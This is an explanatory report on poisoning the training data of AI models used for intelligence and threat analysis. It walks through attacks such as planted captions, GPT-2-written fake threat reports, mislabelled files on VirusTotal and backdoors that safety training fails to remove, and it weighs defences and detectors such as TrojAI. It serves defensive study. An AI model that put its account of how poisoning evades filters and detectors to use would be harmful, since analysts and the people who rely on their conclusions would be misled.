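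The strongest compounding occurs in generative models that train on their own output. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied image generators whose users choose the pictures for the next round of training. With one group of users and many pictures to choose from, the share p of a picture x changes as

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × s(x) / (average of s)

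where s(x) measures how strongly users favour x. If s is 1.5 times higher for one kind of picture than for another, the odds grow by 1.5 each round, as in the harbour example.

In the main experiment, the generator made 50,000 small pictures per round, and simulated users chose 25,000 of them for training. The users liked aeroplanes best, and without an attack the generator gradually produced more of them. The researchers then reversed 20 percent of a set of users' choices between pairs of pictures, picking the reversals that would do the most harm. The generator ended up making mostly the kinds of pictures users liked least, such as horses and ships. Adding some real pictures to each round moved the output towards the mix in the real data, but not back towards what the users preferred.

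An intelligence service resembles this system only if its models write text that later enters their own training data, such as summaries that analysts mark as useful. Outsiders can't mark the summaries, so they would have to influence the analysts' choices through the posts the summaries draw on.

### What limits the drift

Taori and Hashimoto found that feedback does not always run away. Let δ be the amount by which a model exaggerates a bias in its training data. If people label m items per round and the previous model labels k, then under their assumptions the total drift over any number of rounds is at most

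((m + k) / m) × δ

If a model overstates the share of friendly posts by 2 percentage points and people label one post in five, the drift can't exceed 10 points. If they label half, it can't exceed 4, and if they label none, the formula sets no limit. The specialists in the Chinese patent, who check the examples for fine-tuning, would in principle limit the drift in this way. But the limit holds only if the human-labelled data reflects reality. If many of the friendly posts were planted, a specialist who labelled each one correctly would still pass on a false picture of the public mood.

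The results varied between experiments. In one, half of the pictures showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the share that the model labelled as dogs had risen by less than one percentage point. In another, the model labelled the people in pictures of various activities. Women made up about 70 percent of the labels in one group of activities. The first model already gave that label in 90 percent of cases, and after 16 rounds the figure had risen to between 95 and 97 percent, so most of the exaggeration came before any feedback.

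The difference depends partly on how a model handles uncertainty. If two thirds of the pictures in an ambiguous group carry one label, a model that always picks the most likely label will apply it to all of them, while a model that picks labels in proportion will keep the ratio. Taori and Hashimoto's experiments had no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the first type of model. If 45 percent of the posts about indistinguishable grey ships call them fishery vessels, planting enough posts to reach 55 percent could switch the model's label for all of them. Self-labelling would then fill the next training set with the new label.

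### How early and how long

Wang and Feizi proposed measuring an attack by time, whereas defenders usually count the planted items. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is the time between its first and last planted item. An attacker who can post for free can always plant more items, but can't plant any before the day they think of the attack, however many accounts they have.

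They used these measures to design a voting system. Each month, the service trains one new model on that month's data, and the latest 24 models vote on every answer. An attack that began six months ago can have affected at most six models. The other 18 are clean. If they vote for the right answer by a large enough margin, it still wins, even if the attacker controlled all the data collected in those six months.

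A longer training window weakens the protection. An attack that lasts d months can affect d + n − 1 models if each one trains on n months of data. One month of planting therefore affects one model if the training window is one month, but six if it is six months.

In the test with HuffPost headlines, the system could guarantee its answers for a sizeable share of them, even against attacks that had begun 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted 6 to 9 months. It was only slightly less accurate than a single model, which was right only 54 percent of the time. The guarantee is unusually strong for research on poisoning because it covers the whole period of an attack and any number of planted items.

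The method needs reliable dates. A website's owner can put any date on a page, so a service would have to use the date it first collected the page. An old page found late would then count as new, which is safe but wastes information.

A more serious drawback for intelligence is that the vote also resists genuine news. If the navy really replaced its three grey ships last month, only one of the 24 models would have learned about it. A service could use the voting system for things that change slowly, such as the appearance of a ship class, and a newer model for events. It could also have an analyst look at the posts when the two disagree.

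A campaign that runs for two years defeats the vote altogether, since it can reach all 24 models. Governments can easily sustain a campaign that long, and the Pravda network has been publishing for years.

### Steering a model or only damaging it

It is harder to make a model give a particular wrong answer than to make it give any wrong answer. Carlini's results show this most clearly. When the attacker knew none of the training data and planted 1 percent of the unlabelled pictures, the model mislabelled the target in every trial but gave it the intended label in only about half. In the other trials, the model had settled on a different label somewhere along the planted sequence, and that label spread instead.

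Wei and Zhang saw something similar when they reversed users' choices at random. The generator followed users' preferences less well, but results varied a lot between runs and it still made a fair number of aeroplanes. Only reversals chosen by an algorithm reliably moved it towards pictures that users disliked, and the algorithm needed data on users' preferences to choose them.

To steer a model in a chosen direction, an attacker needs planted items that all push it that way, labels that come out as intended, and some idea of how the model already handles similar items. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can do without most of this. Causing errors may be enough for a navy that wants to keep its new frigate out of a search for frigates. The navy might prefer the model to label the ship a fishery vessel, but any label other than frigate would keep it out of the results.

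Damaging the whole model requires poisoning across many subjects or in many rounds. Hu and Duan's theory and Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments both address this kind of attack. In the experiments, the attacker could alter existing examples anywhere in the data, and simply reversing labels worked less well than changes computed from full knowledge of the system. Someone who can only add posts about one harbour is unlikely to make a service's models worse at everything.

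### What the attacker can't see or control

In much of this research, the attacker has information that an outsider wouldn't. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker knows every example and its order in advance, and Hu and Duan's attacker knows the current model and dataset. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) points out that an attacker who poisons a stream of data has to predict the future data and the future states of the model, including the effects of the attacker's own earlier changes. A navy would have to make these predictions without seeing any of the model's outputs.

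Attackers can sometimes poison a model effectively without knowing what data it will collect next. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studied an attacker who doesn't know what data will come next or how it is distributed. The paper put an upper limit on how much worse the attacker does without this knowledge, and its attacks came close to the best possible ones in experiments. But this attacker could alter each item as it arrived. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) considered a weaker and more realistic attacker, and found that the attacker's success against a defended model depended on how easy the learning problem was.

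A stand-in model can partly make up for not seeing the real one, as the malware experiment showed. A government could train one on public data, or buy a commercial OSINT tool that the service might also use. The government would still not know when the service retrains or how long its training window is, and it might never find out whether its posts had any effect.

An attacker cannot be sure that its posts will enter the training data, since collection and filtering may remove most of them. If the model is retrained on only the last six months of data, the attacker would have to keep planting posts to maintain its share of that data, and each new batch gives the platform another chance to notice the accounts.

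Genuine posts are probably the biggest obstacle to the poisoning. Each month, 5,000 new ones arrive that the navy didn't write, and some contradict its story. Enthusiasts photograph the ships, sailors' families mention them by name, and a local paper reports a collision with a ferry. These posts compete directly with the planted ones in the archive and the window, and they gradually move the parameters back in a model that continues from the last one. This protection is much weaker in a data void, where few genuine posts arrive.

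## What happened when systems fed by open-source threat reports were given false ones?

Security companies want early news of hackers and software flaws, known as cyber threat intelligence. This news often appears first in forums, blogs and social media posts, where hackers can write too, so the companies have much the same problem as an intelligence service that uses open sources. Researchers have given false reports and false files to systems that collect cyber threat intelligence, and these are the closest public experiments to poisoning an intelligence service's model.

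### From a post to a stored fact

Suppose a forum post reports that a hacking group is breaking into banks through a flaw in a mail program. A typical system first runs a model that tags the terms it recognises, such as the group and the flaw. A second model takes pairs of tagged terms and predicts how they are related. The system then stores the result as a simple fact:

hacking group – uses – mail program flaw

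A knowledge graph is a network of many such facts that analysts and other programs can query. The same steps could turn a caption from the harbour into "three grey ships – belong to – fisheries agency", and neither model checks whether the post is true.

Adding a fact to the graph changes a stored database but not the models' parameters. If a company also labels posts or files, for example as "malicious", and trains a model on them, a false item can change that model's parameters.

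### Scoring Reddit posts before accepting them

*Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) was an early proposal to score each post's credibility before letting it into a threat intelligence system. It aimed to stop attackers from inventing a security flaw to waste defenders' time, describing a real flaw wrongly so that defenders guard against the wrong attack, or denying that a real flaw exists. A navy could similarly invent a ship, describe a real one wrongly, or deny that it exists.

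The researchers collected 14,500 posts from Reddit's cybersecurity forums and picked 2,000 at random. Five graduate students labelled these as credible or non-credible, with three students reading each post. The researchers kept the 1,206 posts on which the students agreed well enough, 953 of them credible and 253 non-credible.

They then combined two models. One used facts about the post and its author, including the post's length, age, votes and comments, a safety rating for any website it linked to, and the author's karma (points earned from other users' votes). The other turned the security terms in the post into a list of numbers and measured its distance from the average credible post, d₁, and from the average non-credible post, d₂. The reputation score was

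1 − d₁ / (d₁ + d₂)

A post about a working attack on certain websites scored 0.79, while a post mocking a cryptocurrency's botched repair scored 0.10. Since the score depends on vocabulary, a false claim written in the usual technical language could score high.

On a test set with equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, the first model was right 58 percent of the time, the second 67 percent and the combination 71.5 percent. The combination accepted 26 percent of the non-credible posts and rejected 31 percent of the credible ones. In the students' sample, 21 percent of posts were non-credible. At those error rates, the combination would have lowered that share to about 9 percent, while rejecting nearly a third of the credible posts.

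It would probably do worse against a real adversary, because none of the posts had been written to fool it and the researchers had dropped the posts that the students disagreed on most. The strongest signs of credibility were the post's age and length, the linked website's rating and the author's karma. An adversary can write a long post that links to the BBC, and can post it from real people's accounts, which the operators behind Turkey's fake trends used. Relying on age is also a problem, because the reason to read Reddit is to get news before it reaches the official databases.

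Sources with good reputations can also spread false reports. Khurana and colleagues cite the 2013 hacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, when a false report of explosions at the White House sent the Dow Jones index down 145 points in two minutes. The account would presumably have had a high reputation score. The researchers tested only the filter, so their experiment didn't change a database or any model that relied on one.

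### Fake reports written by GPT-2

Three years later, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues fed false reports to a working system in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*. They generated the reports with a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model (117 million parameters), which they fine-tuned on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 official records of software flaws and 500 technical reports on hacking groups. Given the opening sentence of a real report, the model made up the rest. One fake report described a Chinese state hacking group as Russian.

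Ten security professionals with an average of 15 years' experience then each judged 28 real texts and 28 fakes. They accepted 220 of the 280 fakes as real (79 percent), and 206 of the 280 real texts (74 percent). Overall they were right 47.5 percent of the time, about what guessing would give. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8 percent, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The professionals accepted about three quarters of all the texts, real and fake. This shows that they couldn't tell the two apart, not that the fakes were especially convincing. They also weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas an analyst at work could compare a surprising claim with other reports.

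Next, the researchers ran a fake report through their own system for building knowledge graphs. The report began with a real headline about the SolarWinds hack, a large breach discovered in 2020, followed by near-nonsense about a malicious user who "clicks an icon" to connect a service page to a target. The system still stored "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as methods used in the hack. A query for campaigns that involved clicking an icon then returned the SolarWinds hack, and a query for the methods used in that hack returned four answers, two of them false.

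The fake report therefore changed a stored database and the answers drawn from it. The paper lists "model corruption" among the effects, but the researchers didn't retrain a model on the graph. They described only one example, so there is no success rate. The errors in that example would hardly have helped a hacker. Ranade and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do more damage by getting chosen internet addresses listed as harmless in the graph, but they left this for future work.

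One post among thousands usually has little influence on a model's parameters, but the example shows that a graph can store a fact that appears only once. If a service built its graph this way, a single caption could be enough to assign the three grey ships to the fisheries agency.

### False files on VirusTotal

The best-known real incident involved files instead of text. VirusTotal is a website where anyone can submit a file for more than 70 antivirus programs to scan. It keeps the files and the verdicts, and many researchers and companies use them to train malware detectors.

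In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They found that someone had used a tool to rewrite one program's code and submitted many versions of it to VirusTotal in a short time. The versions were 74 to 98 percent similar in code and were all compiled at the same moment. Some wouldn't run, but they still counted as part of the ransomware family. This account comes from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE classifies the case as poisoning and lists the culprit as unknown.

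The incident certainly changed a shared collection of files, but it is less clear whether it changed any model. Ranade and colleagues write that it "compromised several intrusion detection systems", though MITRE's entry doesn't mention any company's detector getting worse. The motive is unknown, and whoever submitted the files may just have been checking whether antivirus programs would recognise the altered versions.

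A more recent experiment shows how such a collection could mislead a model. In *Trust Under Siege* (2026), Lan, Demetrio and colleagues put small pieces of known malware into harmless Android apps without making the apps do anything harmful. They submitted 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where, on average, 13 of 62 antivirus programs flagged each one. None flagged any of the 20,284 apps the researchers had repackaged without the malware. VirusTotal later deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request.

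So the outsiders got the wrong labels they needed from a source that many people trust.

To avoid polluting VirusTotal further, the researchers simulated the effect on training, using about 40,000 apps and five detectors. They tried to make the detectors classify TikTok as malware by adding five altered copies of it, labelled as malicious, which made up 0.015 percent of the training data. With each detector set to allow false alarms on 1 percent of harmless apps, four of the five flagged the real TikTok as malicious in every trial, and the fifth did so in 80 percent. With a stricter limit of 0.1 percent, the success rate ranged from zero to 90 percent across the detectors. The copies existed only as the lists of numbers that the detectors take as input, so this part of the attack is less realistic than the test on VirusTotal.

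Making the detectors worse overall took far more planted data. When mislabelled harmless apps made up 1 percent of the training data, the share of malware caught at the stricter limit fell only from 85 to 84 percent for the best detector, but from 55 to 43 percent for the weakest.

The researchers also tried a defence that discards training examples whose labels differ from those of the most similar examples. It was unreliable against the TikTok attack, probably because the planted copies resembled one another and all had the same wrong label. Even without an attack, the defence at its stricter limit cut the share of malware that one detector caught from 67 to 19 percent.

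### A filter for a continuous stream of malware

Dolejš and colleagues also tested a defence in their May 2026 study of a malware pipeline, in which mislabelled files lowered a detector's detection rate from 94.7 to 86.0 percent. They used three models to screen files before they entered the training data. One examined the mix of bytes in each file, another its text and the software libraries it used, and the third its structure. The pipeline accepted a file automatically only if all three models agreed on it.

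This filter stopped 95.6 percent of the most heavily altered files, and the model that examined structure stopped 94.2 percent by itself. But the heavily altered files did little harm. Even when they made up nearly 7 percent of the training data, the detector's detection rate fell only to about 93 percent. The researchers write that their filter also detects the more harmful, lightly altered files well, but they give no rate.

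The filter also held back 15.5 percent of the clean data. At 560,000 new samples a day, that could mean about 87,000 files for people to check or throw away.

The study changed a trained model, but the researchers took the wrong labels as given and assumed that the attacker analysed files in roughly the same way as the company did. They also used only 12,500 files and call the evaluation preliminary. The filter's success may be the result that transfers least to intelligence work, because altering a program leaves traces in its structure, while a false caption can have exactly the same form as a true one.

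### What newer language models change

GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. The fakes that the ten professionals caught tended to contain more language errors, which current models rarely make. Professionals with only the text to go on would probably do no better today, though nobody seems to have publicly repeated the test with a 2026 model. One defence that Ranade and colleagues proposed, looking for mistakes that machines make and people don't, is less useful now for the same reason.

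Newer research has begun to use language models for both attack and defense. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* describes a project that generates fake threat reports, rates their quality and tries to detect them. Janku, Xiao and Caris, in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, propose using a language model to check whether a reported threat is authentic, and note that there has been little work on detecting fabricated ones. A model that can search other sources could catch errors that the ten professionals could not check. But if it searches the same forums the attacker has posted on, it may find several planted reports that agree.

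Some companies now connect AI agents directly to their stored knowledge. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) covers the corruption of knowledge graphs that such agents consult, which is closer to contaminated retrieval than to poisoned training. *CLIProv* (2025), which presents a system that matches threat reports with records of activity on a computer, warns that fake reports could teach such a system the wrong patterns during training. It suggests including known fakes in the training data as examples of what to reject.

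### How close is this to state intelligence?

The process of collecting cyber threat intelligence is very similar to the one intelligence agencies use. Arazzi, Arikkat and colleagues (2023), in *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe it as a cycle of planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and feedback. The US Department of Defense also helped to fund the GPT-2 study, and Ranade and Piplai, in *A Dynamic Pipeline for Cybersecurity Information Extraction and Understanding*, thank the NSA for its support and name a mentor there. This shows official interest, but not that the NSA uses such a system.

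The tests differ in what they changed and in where the labels or facts came from, and both affect how well they carry over.

| Test | What changed | Source of the labels or facts |
|---|---|---|
| Khurana and colleagues | Nothing (a filter only) | Graduate students |
| Ranade and colleagues | A stored graph and its answers | Models that extract facts from text |
| VirusTotal incident | A shared collection of files | Antivirus programs |
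| Lan and colleagues | Verdicts on 160 apps, and models in a simulation | Antivirus programs, then simulated labels |
| Dolejš and colleagues | A trained model | Wrong labels assigned by the researchers |

Labels are easier to check in computer security. An analyst can take a suspicious file apart or run it on an isolated machine, and will usually find out what it does. Examining a caption more closely doesn't reveal who owns the ships it describes, though an intelligence service, unlike a security company, may have satellite pictures or intercepted messages that settle the question.

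Services don't publish how much human review they do, so it is hard to compare. No one approved the false SolarWinds facts before the system stored them. In the Chinese patent for an intelligence model, specialists check the fine-tuning examples, which would probably have stopped the sentence about clicking an icon. But a specialist who only reads the text may not help much against a fluent fake, judging by the ten professionals.

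A government has more reason than most criminals to spend years on a deception, and an error about a frigate could do more harm than a false alarm about TikTok. The greater potential harm also gives an intelligence service more reason to confirm an important claim before acting on it, although it can't do this for thousands of routine claims.

The biggest difference is probably what the attacker can learn. Someone who alters a malware file can submit it to VirusTotal, read the verdicts and try again, and can often buy the product they want to fool. A navy can't test its captions on a foreign intelligence service this way, so the success rates in the malware experiments are likely higher than an attacker would achieve in intelligence work. The GPT-2 example depends less on such feedback, since the fake report got into the graph on the first attempt and nobody had tailored it to the system.

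## How can a collector keep planted content out of its training data?

Most of the threat-intelligence systems in those experiments had one filter or none on the content they collected. An intelligence service can add a check at every stage, from collecting a page to releasing a model, so that a planted caption that gets past one check still has to get past the others. Researchers have measured how well some filters and many backdoor detectors work. They seem to have published no measurements for delays, limits on each source or rollback, so the case for these rests on reasoning and on experiments designed to test something else.

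### Keeping the original and its history

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, when it was collected and how it has changed. For the photograph of three grey ships, a useful record would include the file as it arrived, its web address, the account that posted it and the time of collection by the service's own clock. Translations, crops and labels would be new entries, each naming the person or model that made it. The NSA and its partners recommend much of this in their May 2025 guidance, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) co-wrote and also published. They also want people to sign their changes, in addition to the hash checks and the protected database.

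The record prevents undetected tampering after collection, but its main use is tracing planted content discovered later. If a platform exposes a network of fake accounts two years after the service collected their posts, a good record lets the service find every post from those accounts, every label that depended on one and every model that trained on them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a related technique called poison forensics in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This technique traces a model's wrong answer back to the training items responsible, which is possible only if someone has kept those items.

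Provenance doesn't help if the item was already false when the service collected it. The agencies acknowledge this limit for content credentials, which are signed details of a picture's origin and edits. A staged photograph of the harbour could have genuine credentials.

Keeping collected data requires storage and may also conflict with privacy law. H.R. 5167, an intelligence bill that a committee of the U.S. Congress reported to the House, has a section on purging public and commercial data about Americans that agencies collected incidentally. An agency that deletes such data also loses evidence of what its model was trained on.

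### Fetching a page more than once

A service can fetch the same page from two network locations to look for cloaking, or on two dates to look for changes. Graf and colleagues propose that developers use the second check on training data, comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating the page as riskier if new comments have appeared.

They haven't tested this, and it would flag almost every news site with an active comment section. Comparing the article, captions and comments separately would probably work better. A caption that changes from "frigates" to "fishery vessels" after three years deserves attention, and so does a sudden burst of comments under an old story. Neither check catches a page that was false from its first day and looks the same to everyone.

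Each extra visit also shows the website's owner another internet address. If the owner is a government the service is monitoring, it may learn to recognise more of the service's crawlers. Operators of commercial crawlers can mostly ignore this risk.

### Treating comments separately

Ordinary filters accept or reject whole pages, so a false comment can get in with a good article. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, or filtering them separately by quality and age. This looks feasible because WordPress ran the comments on 85.2 percent of the pages that had them, so software that recognised WordPress's layout would handle most of them.

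The developer of a general-purpose model would lose little by removing comments, but an intelligence service that wants to know the mood in a port town might lose its best evidence. The service could instead store each comment as a separate item with its own author and date, then use comments to train a model of public mood but not a model that answers factual questions.

Another of their suggestions is to give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. If wᵢ is the weight of item i, training minimises

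Σ wᵢ × (error on item i)

If a collector gives comments a weight of 0.2 when they come from pages that accept posts without an account, five planted comments count as much as one ordinary item. The poisoner can respond by posting five times as many. In Graf and colleagues' count, only about 23 percent of the pages with comment systems accepted such posts, so most pages would keep their full weight, including those where an operator had registered fake accounts.

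General-purpose filters look for statistically unusual items. According to NIST, they work better when the poison is a fairly large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. One early method adds each item to the training data and rejects it if the model's accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation, and a planted friendly comment about the navy would pass because it doesn't have to make the model less accurate on the test data.

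### Counting independent origins

For data crawled from the web, the joint guidance recommends relying on consensus. For example, a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This makes it harder for someone with one website to poison the data, but the Pravda network has about 150 and could get a false caption accepted by publishing it on 50 of them. The rule would also reject a ship-spotter's genuine photograph that appears on only one site. This could harm intelligence work, because the most valuable picture of a new ship may exist in only one place.

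Counting independent origins would be better. Software can group pages that share long runs of text or the same picture, then weight each group as one item. In the earlier example of a minor port, 50 copies of a planted story and five genuine pages made the planted share 91 percent. If the 50 copies count as one origin and the five genuine pages are independent, the share falls to 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 percent.

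Text matching also finds copies that a list of blocked websites would miss, such as the official wording that Waight and colleagues found on unofficial Chinese sites. Collectors can also use investigators' findings to group sites, whatever the wording of their articles. Viginum traced the Pravda sites to one network, for example, so a collector could treat them all as one origin.

Grouping copies of the same content fails if an operator has a language model write 50 different versions of a story, or takes 50 different photographs of one staged scene. It can also wrongly group separate accounts, such as those of two honest witnesses who quote the same official statement. For some purposes, the number of copies matters. If 200 newspapers print one agency report about ships, they provide only one piece of evidence about the ships, but the number of copies is good evidence of what readers have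 seen.

### Waiting before training

NIST points out that attackers relied on systems that kept learning after release in three well-known incidents, involving Tay, VirusTotal and Gmail's spam filter. The motive in the VirusTotal case is unknown. In the Gmail case, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead the filter so that their later messages would get through.

A service can hold new material for a set period, say 30 days, before any model trains on it. The wait helps only if the service checks the material again during that time. The service can revisit the page, look for corrections, and set aside posts that have disappeared or whose authors the platform has suspended.

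Evidence from other settings suggests that a collector could catch some planted content by waiting even a short time. Wikipedia's editors revert about 90 percent of bad edits within a day. The operators behind Turkey's false trends usually deleted their posts within ten minutes, so a collector who checked again an hour later would have found most of them gone. Longer waits may add little, since more than half of those operators' accounts were still on Twitter in July 2020, at least ten months after the last attacks in the study. Waiting also doesn't help a collector catch false claims that nobody notices.

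Delay also reduces warning time. If a service retrains monthly on material at least 30 days old, the newest material its model has learned from is 30 days old on the day of release and about 60 days old just before the next one. Analysts can still search for new posts, but a sorting model that hasn't learned a new ship's name or new slang for mobilisation may never show them the relevant ones. The service could use a shorter delay for its own satellite pictures than for anonymous posts. It could also have people read some of the newest posts before any model sorts them, though this takes staff time.

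### Limiting each source's share

Limiting how much any one source can contribute forces a poisoner to control more sources. In the invented harbour collection, a navy planted 250 posts among 5,000 genuine ones, or 4.8 percent of the total. If the service accepts at most five posts a month from each account, a dozen accounts can add only 60, or 1.2 percent. The navy would need 50 accounts to plant all 250. Running 50 accounts is more work than running a dozen, but Turkey's operators had over 108,000 accounts.

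A limit on how much data one source may supply has to apply to the operator where possible, because a cap of 1 percent per website does little against someone who owns 150 websites. The limit can also exclude more genuine material than a collector expects. An enthusiast who photographs every arrival would lose most of his pictures, and the only local newspaper in a small port may supply half of the available material about it.

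A limit set as a percentage of the corpus protects poorly against backdoors. In a corpus of 100 million documents, 0.01 percent is 10,000 documents, forty times the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A service worried about backdoors would also need to limit the number of items, and a limit of 250 would not be safe against every attack.

A service can also use origins to set up voting among models, a method the joint guidance recommends in a general form. It could split its data among 25 models, keeping everything from one origin together, and let the models vote on each answer. If 16 label a ship a frigate and nine label it a fishery vessel, an attacker has to change four votes to reverse the result. Because each origin reaches only one model, that would take items from at least four origins that the service had failed to link. But each model trains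 on only a twenty-fifth of the data, or about 200 of the harbour's 5,000 posts.

NIST also discusses differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single item, usually by adding random noise. In its basic form, adding or removing one item can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. For k items, the limit is e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one planted post can raise the probability of a particular wrong answer by at most about 11 percent. For 250 posts, the limit is a factor of e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which is too large to guarantee any protection. The method may still weaken a larger attack in practice, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

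### Comparing a new model with an old one

Before release, a service can run the new model and a frozen earlier one on the same stored posts and compare their answers. NIST writes that damage to a whole model usually shows up in standard accuracy scores, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. The service therefore has to compare the answers subject by subject. If 50 of 10,000 test captions concern the harbour and the new model wrongly changes 40 of them from "naval vessel" to "fishery vessel", overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, even though 80 percent of the harbour answers have changed.

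A collector needs more than one frozen model to compare against, because poisoning can be gradual. If planted posts shift a model's estimate of public mood by one point a month, each comparison with the previous month's model looks harmless, but a comparison with a model from two years ago shows a 24-point shift. The older model must itself be reasonably clean, which is harder to establish if it began as somebody else's pretrained model.

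The wording of the joint guidance is unhelpful here. It treats gradual changes in the data as probably ordinary drift, and abrupt ones as more likely to be signs of an attack. That may suit a company whose data changes slowly, but a government that planted posts over two years would cause gradual changes that look like drift, and the start of a real war would cause abrupt ones that look like an attack. The agencies also advise regular retraining as a remedy for drift, which gives a patient poisoner more chances to get planted content into the model.

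A comparison shows that the model changed, but not whether its new answers are right, since the ships may really have joined the fisheries agency. To check, the service needs test questions whose answers come from sources outsiders can't write, such as its own satellite pictures. It also has to keep the questions out of every training set. If a model gets 90 percent right, its score will typically vary by about 3 points from one set of 100 questions to another, so small changes on one harbour mean little. The questions also go out of date, and they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

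If a new model fails these tests, the service can go back to the old one, provided it kept that model's parameters, the list of training items and the software that prepared them. It then removes the suspect items and trains again. Going back discards whatever the newer model learned correctly, which might matter a great deal during a crisis. It also doesn't correct labels that the bad model has already written into databases and later training sets, so the service needs to record which model version produced each label.

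### Looking for backdoors in finished models

An agency that acquires a model from someone else may not have any of its training data to check. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, worked on this problem from 2020. Its teams built detectors that examine a finished model and estimate how likely it is to contain a backdoor. Evaluators then tested the detectors on clean and backdoored models that the teams hadn't seen. In the programme's final report, dated January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

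Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and needs no test inputs, but it works best when the tester has similar clean and poisoned models to compare, and it gets much weaker as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself, a change to the input that consistently makes the model give the same wrong answer. The report calls this arguably the programme's most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing power. Language models are especially hard to search because a trigger could be almost any phrase, or even an abstract idea.

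The best detectors did well against strong backdoors. In one round with large language models, each trigger in the official test models worked more than 95 percent of the time, and the top four detectors ranked every backdoored model above every clean one. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and in the worst case they did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors made much less difference. The median drop in detection score was below 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

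Twelve models are a small sample, but the result matters because an outsider who plants content would probably create a weak backdoor. Carlini and Terzis's checkerboard square worked only about half the time. A weak backdoor may still be enough for a navy whose ships pass the same cameras every week.

A person still has to understand what a detector finds. One TrojAI team entered a competition to recover triggers from an image model and turn them into recognisable pictures. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

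| Kind of trigger | Share of people who identified each one |
|---|---|
| Small patch added to the picture | Clownfish 92%, smiley face 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% |
| Texture or style over the whole picture | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% |
| Ordinary object in the scene | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% |

The team came second on average. The method might help with a symbol painted on a ship, because such a symbol is most like a patch. However, the competitors knew these 12 triggers in advance. A camouflage pattern covering the hull would probably be harder.

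Removing a backdoor is even harder. Reese and colleagues say that how to remove one completely without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. They also review earlier research in which safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. The training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor.

TrojAI was not designed to solve most of the problems that planted web content creates. Finding poisoned items in a corpus was outside its initial scope, and it did little or no work on models with more than seven billion parameters, which excludes many of the models agencies would want to use. Its detectors also look for behaviour that depends on a trigger, and a model that has simply learned that the grey ships belong to a fisheries agency has no trigger.

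Since nobody can be certain that a model hasn't been poisoned, NIST recommends treating it as an untrusted part of a larger system and limiting the harm its outputs can do. For a model that sorts posts, that could mean having people read a random sample of what it discards. If the model wrongly discards 50 posts about new frigates and people read 1 percent of all discarded posts, the chance that they see at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Reading 5 percent raises that chance to about 92 percent.

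### What official guidance requires

The joint guidance applies to owners of US national security systems, among others, but it only makes recommendations. The agencies say they can't prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor". They advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid it until better trust infrastructure exists, but an open-source intelligence service can hardly follow that advice.

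The agencies suggest that suppliers certify their models and datasets as free of "known" compromised data, but an honest supplier could certify a corpus containing a lot of poisoned data that nobody had found. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if there are few of them. This makes sense for estimating public mood but, like a limit on shares, protects poorly against backdoors.

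US intelligence policy on open sources is stricter about reports than about training data. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), provides for citations that describe the source and give the date of an online post, or the date of access if the posting date is unknown. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard for citing public and commercial information. Federal News Network reports that the standard covers AI services, including classification models and generative AI, and calls for descriptions of a source's credibility. It also directs agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data.

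These rules help the reader of a report, and could help a service find reports that relied on a model later found to be poisoned. But public accounts of the rules mention no requirement to evaluate a post before a model trains on it. A harbour caption might therefore enter a training set without a citation, even if an analyst would have to cite it carefully in a report.

The policy may change soon. According to an undated notice on ODNI's *Policies* page, the intelligence community's policies are under review for compliance with executive direction. The current open-source strategy runs only to 2026, and H.R. 5167 has a section on updating the directives that concern open sources.

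### Propaganda that analysts need

The joint guidance says that "suspicious data should not be stored" and that organisations should use authoritative sources as far as possible. A hospital could follow both rules, but an intelligence service needs to study suspicious material. If a navy starts claiming that its frigates are fishery vessels, for example, the claim may be the first sign that it is hiding a deployment. Relying on authoritative sources may not help either, because in some countries that means the state newspaper, which may itself publish planted content.

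As a compromise, a collector can leave such material out of training but keep it in a retrieval store and show its source with every answer. Analysts could then read it the day it appeared without it changing the model's parameters, and the service could delete or relabel it at any time.

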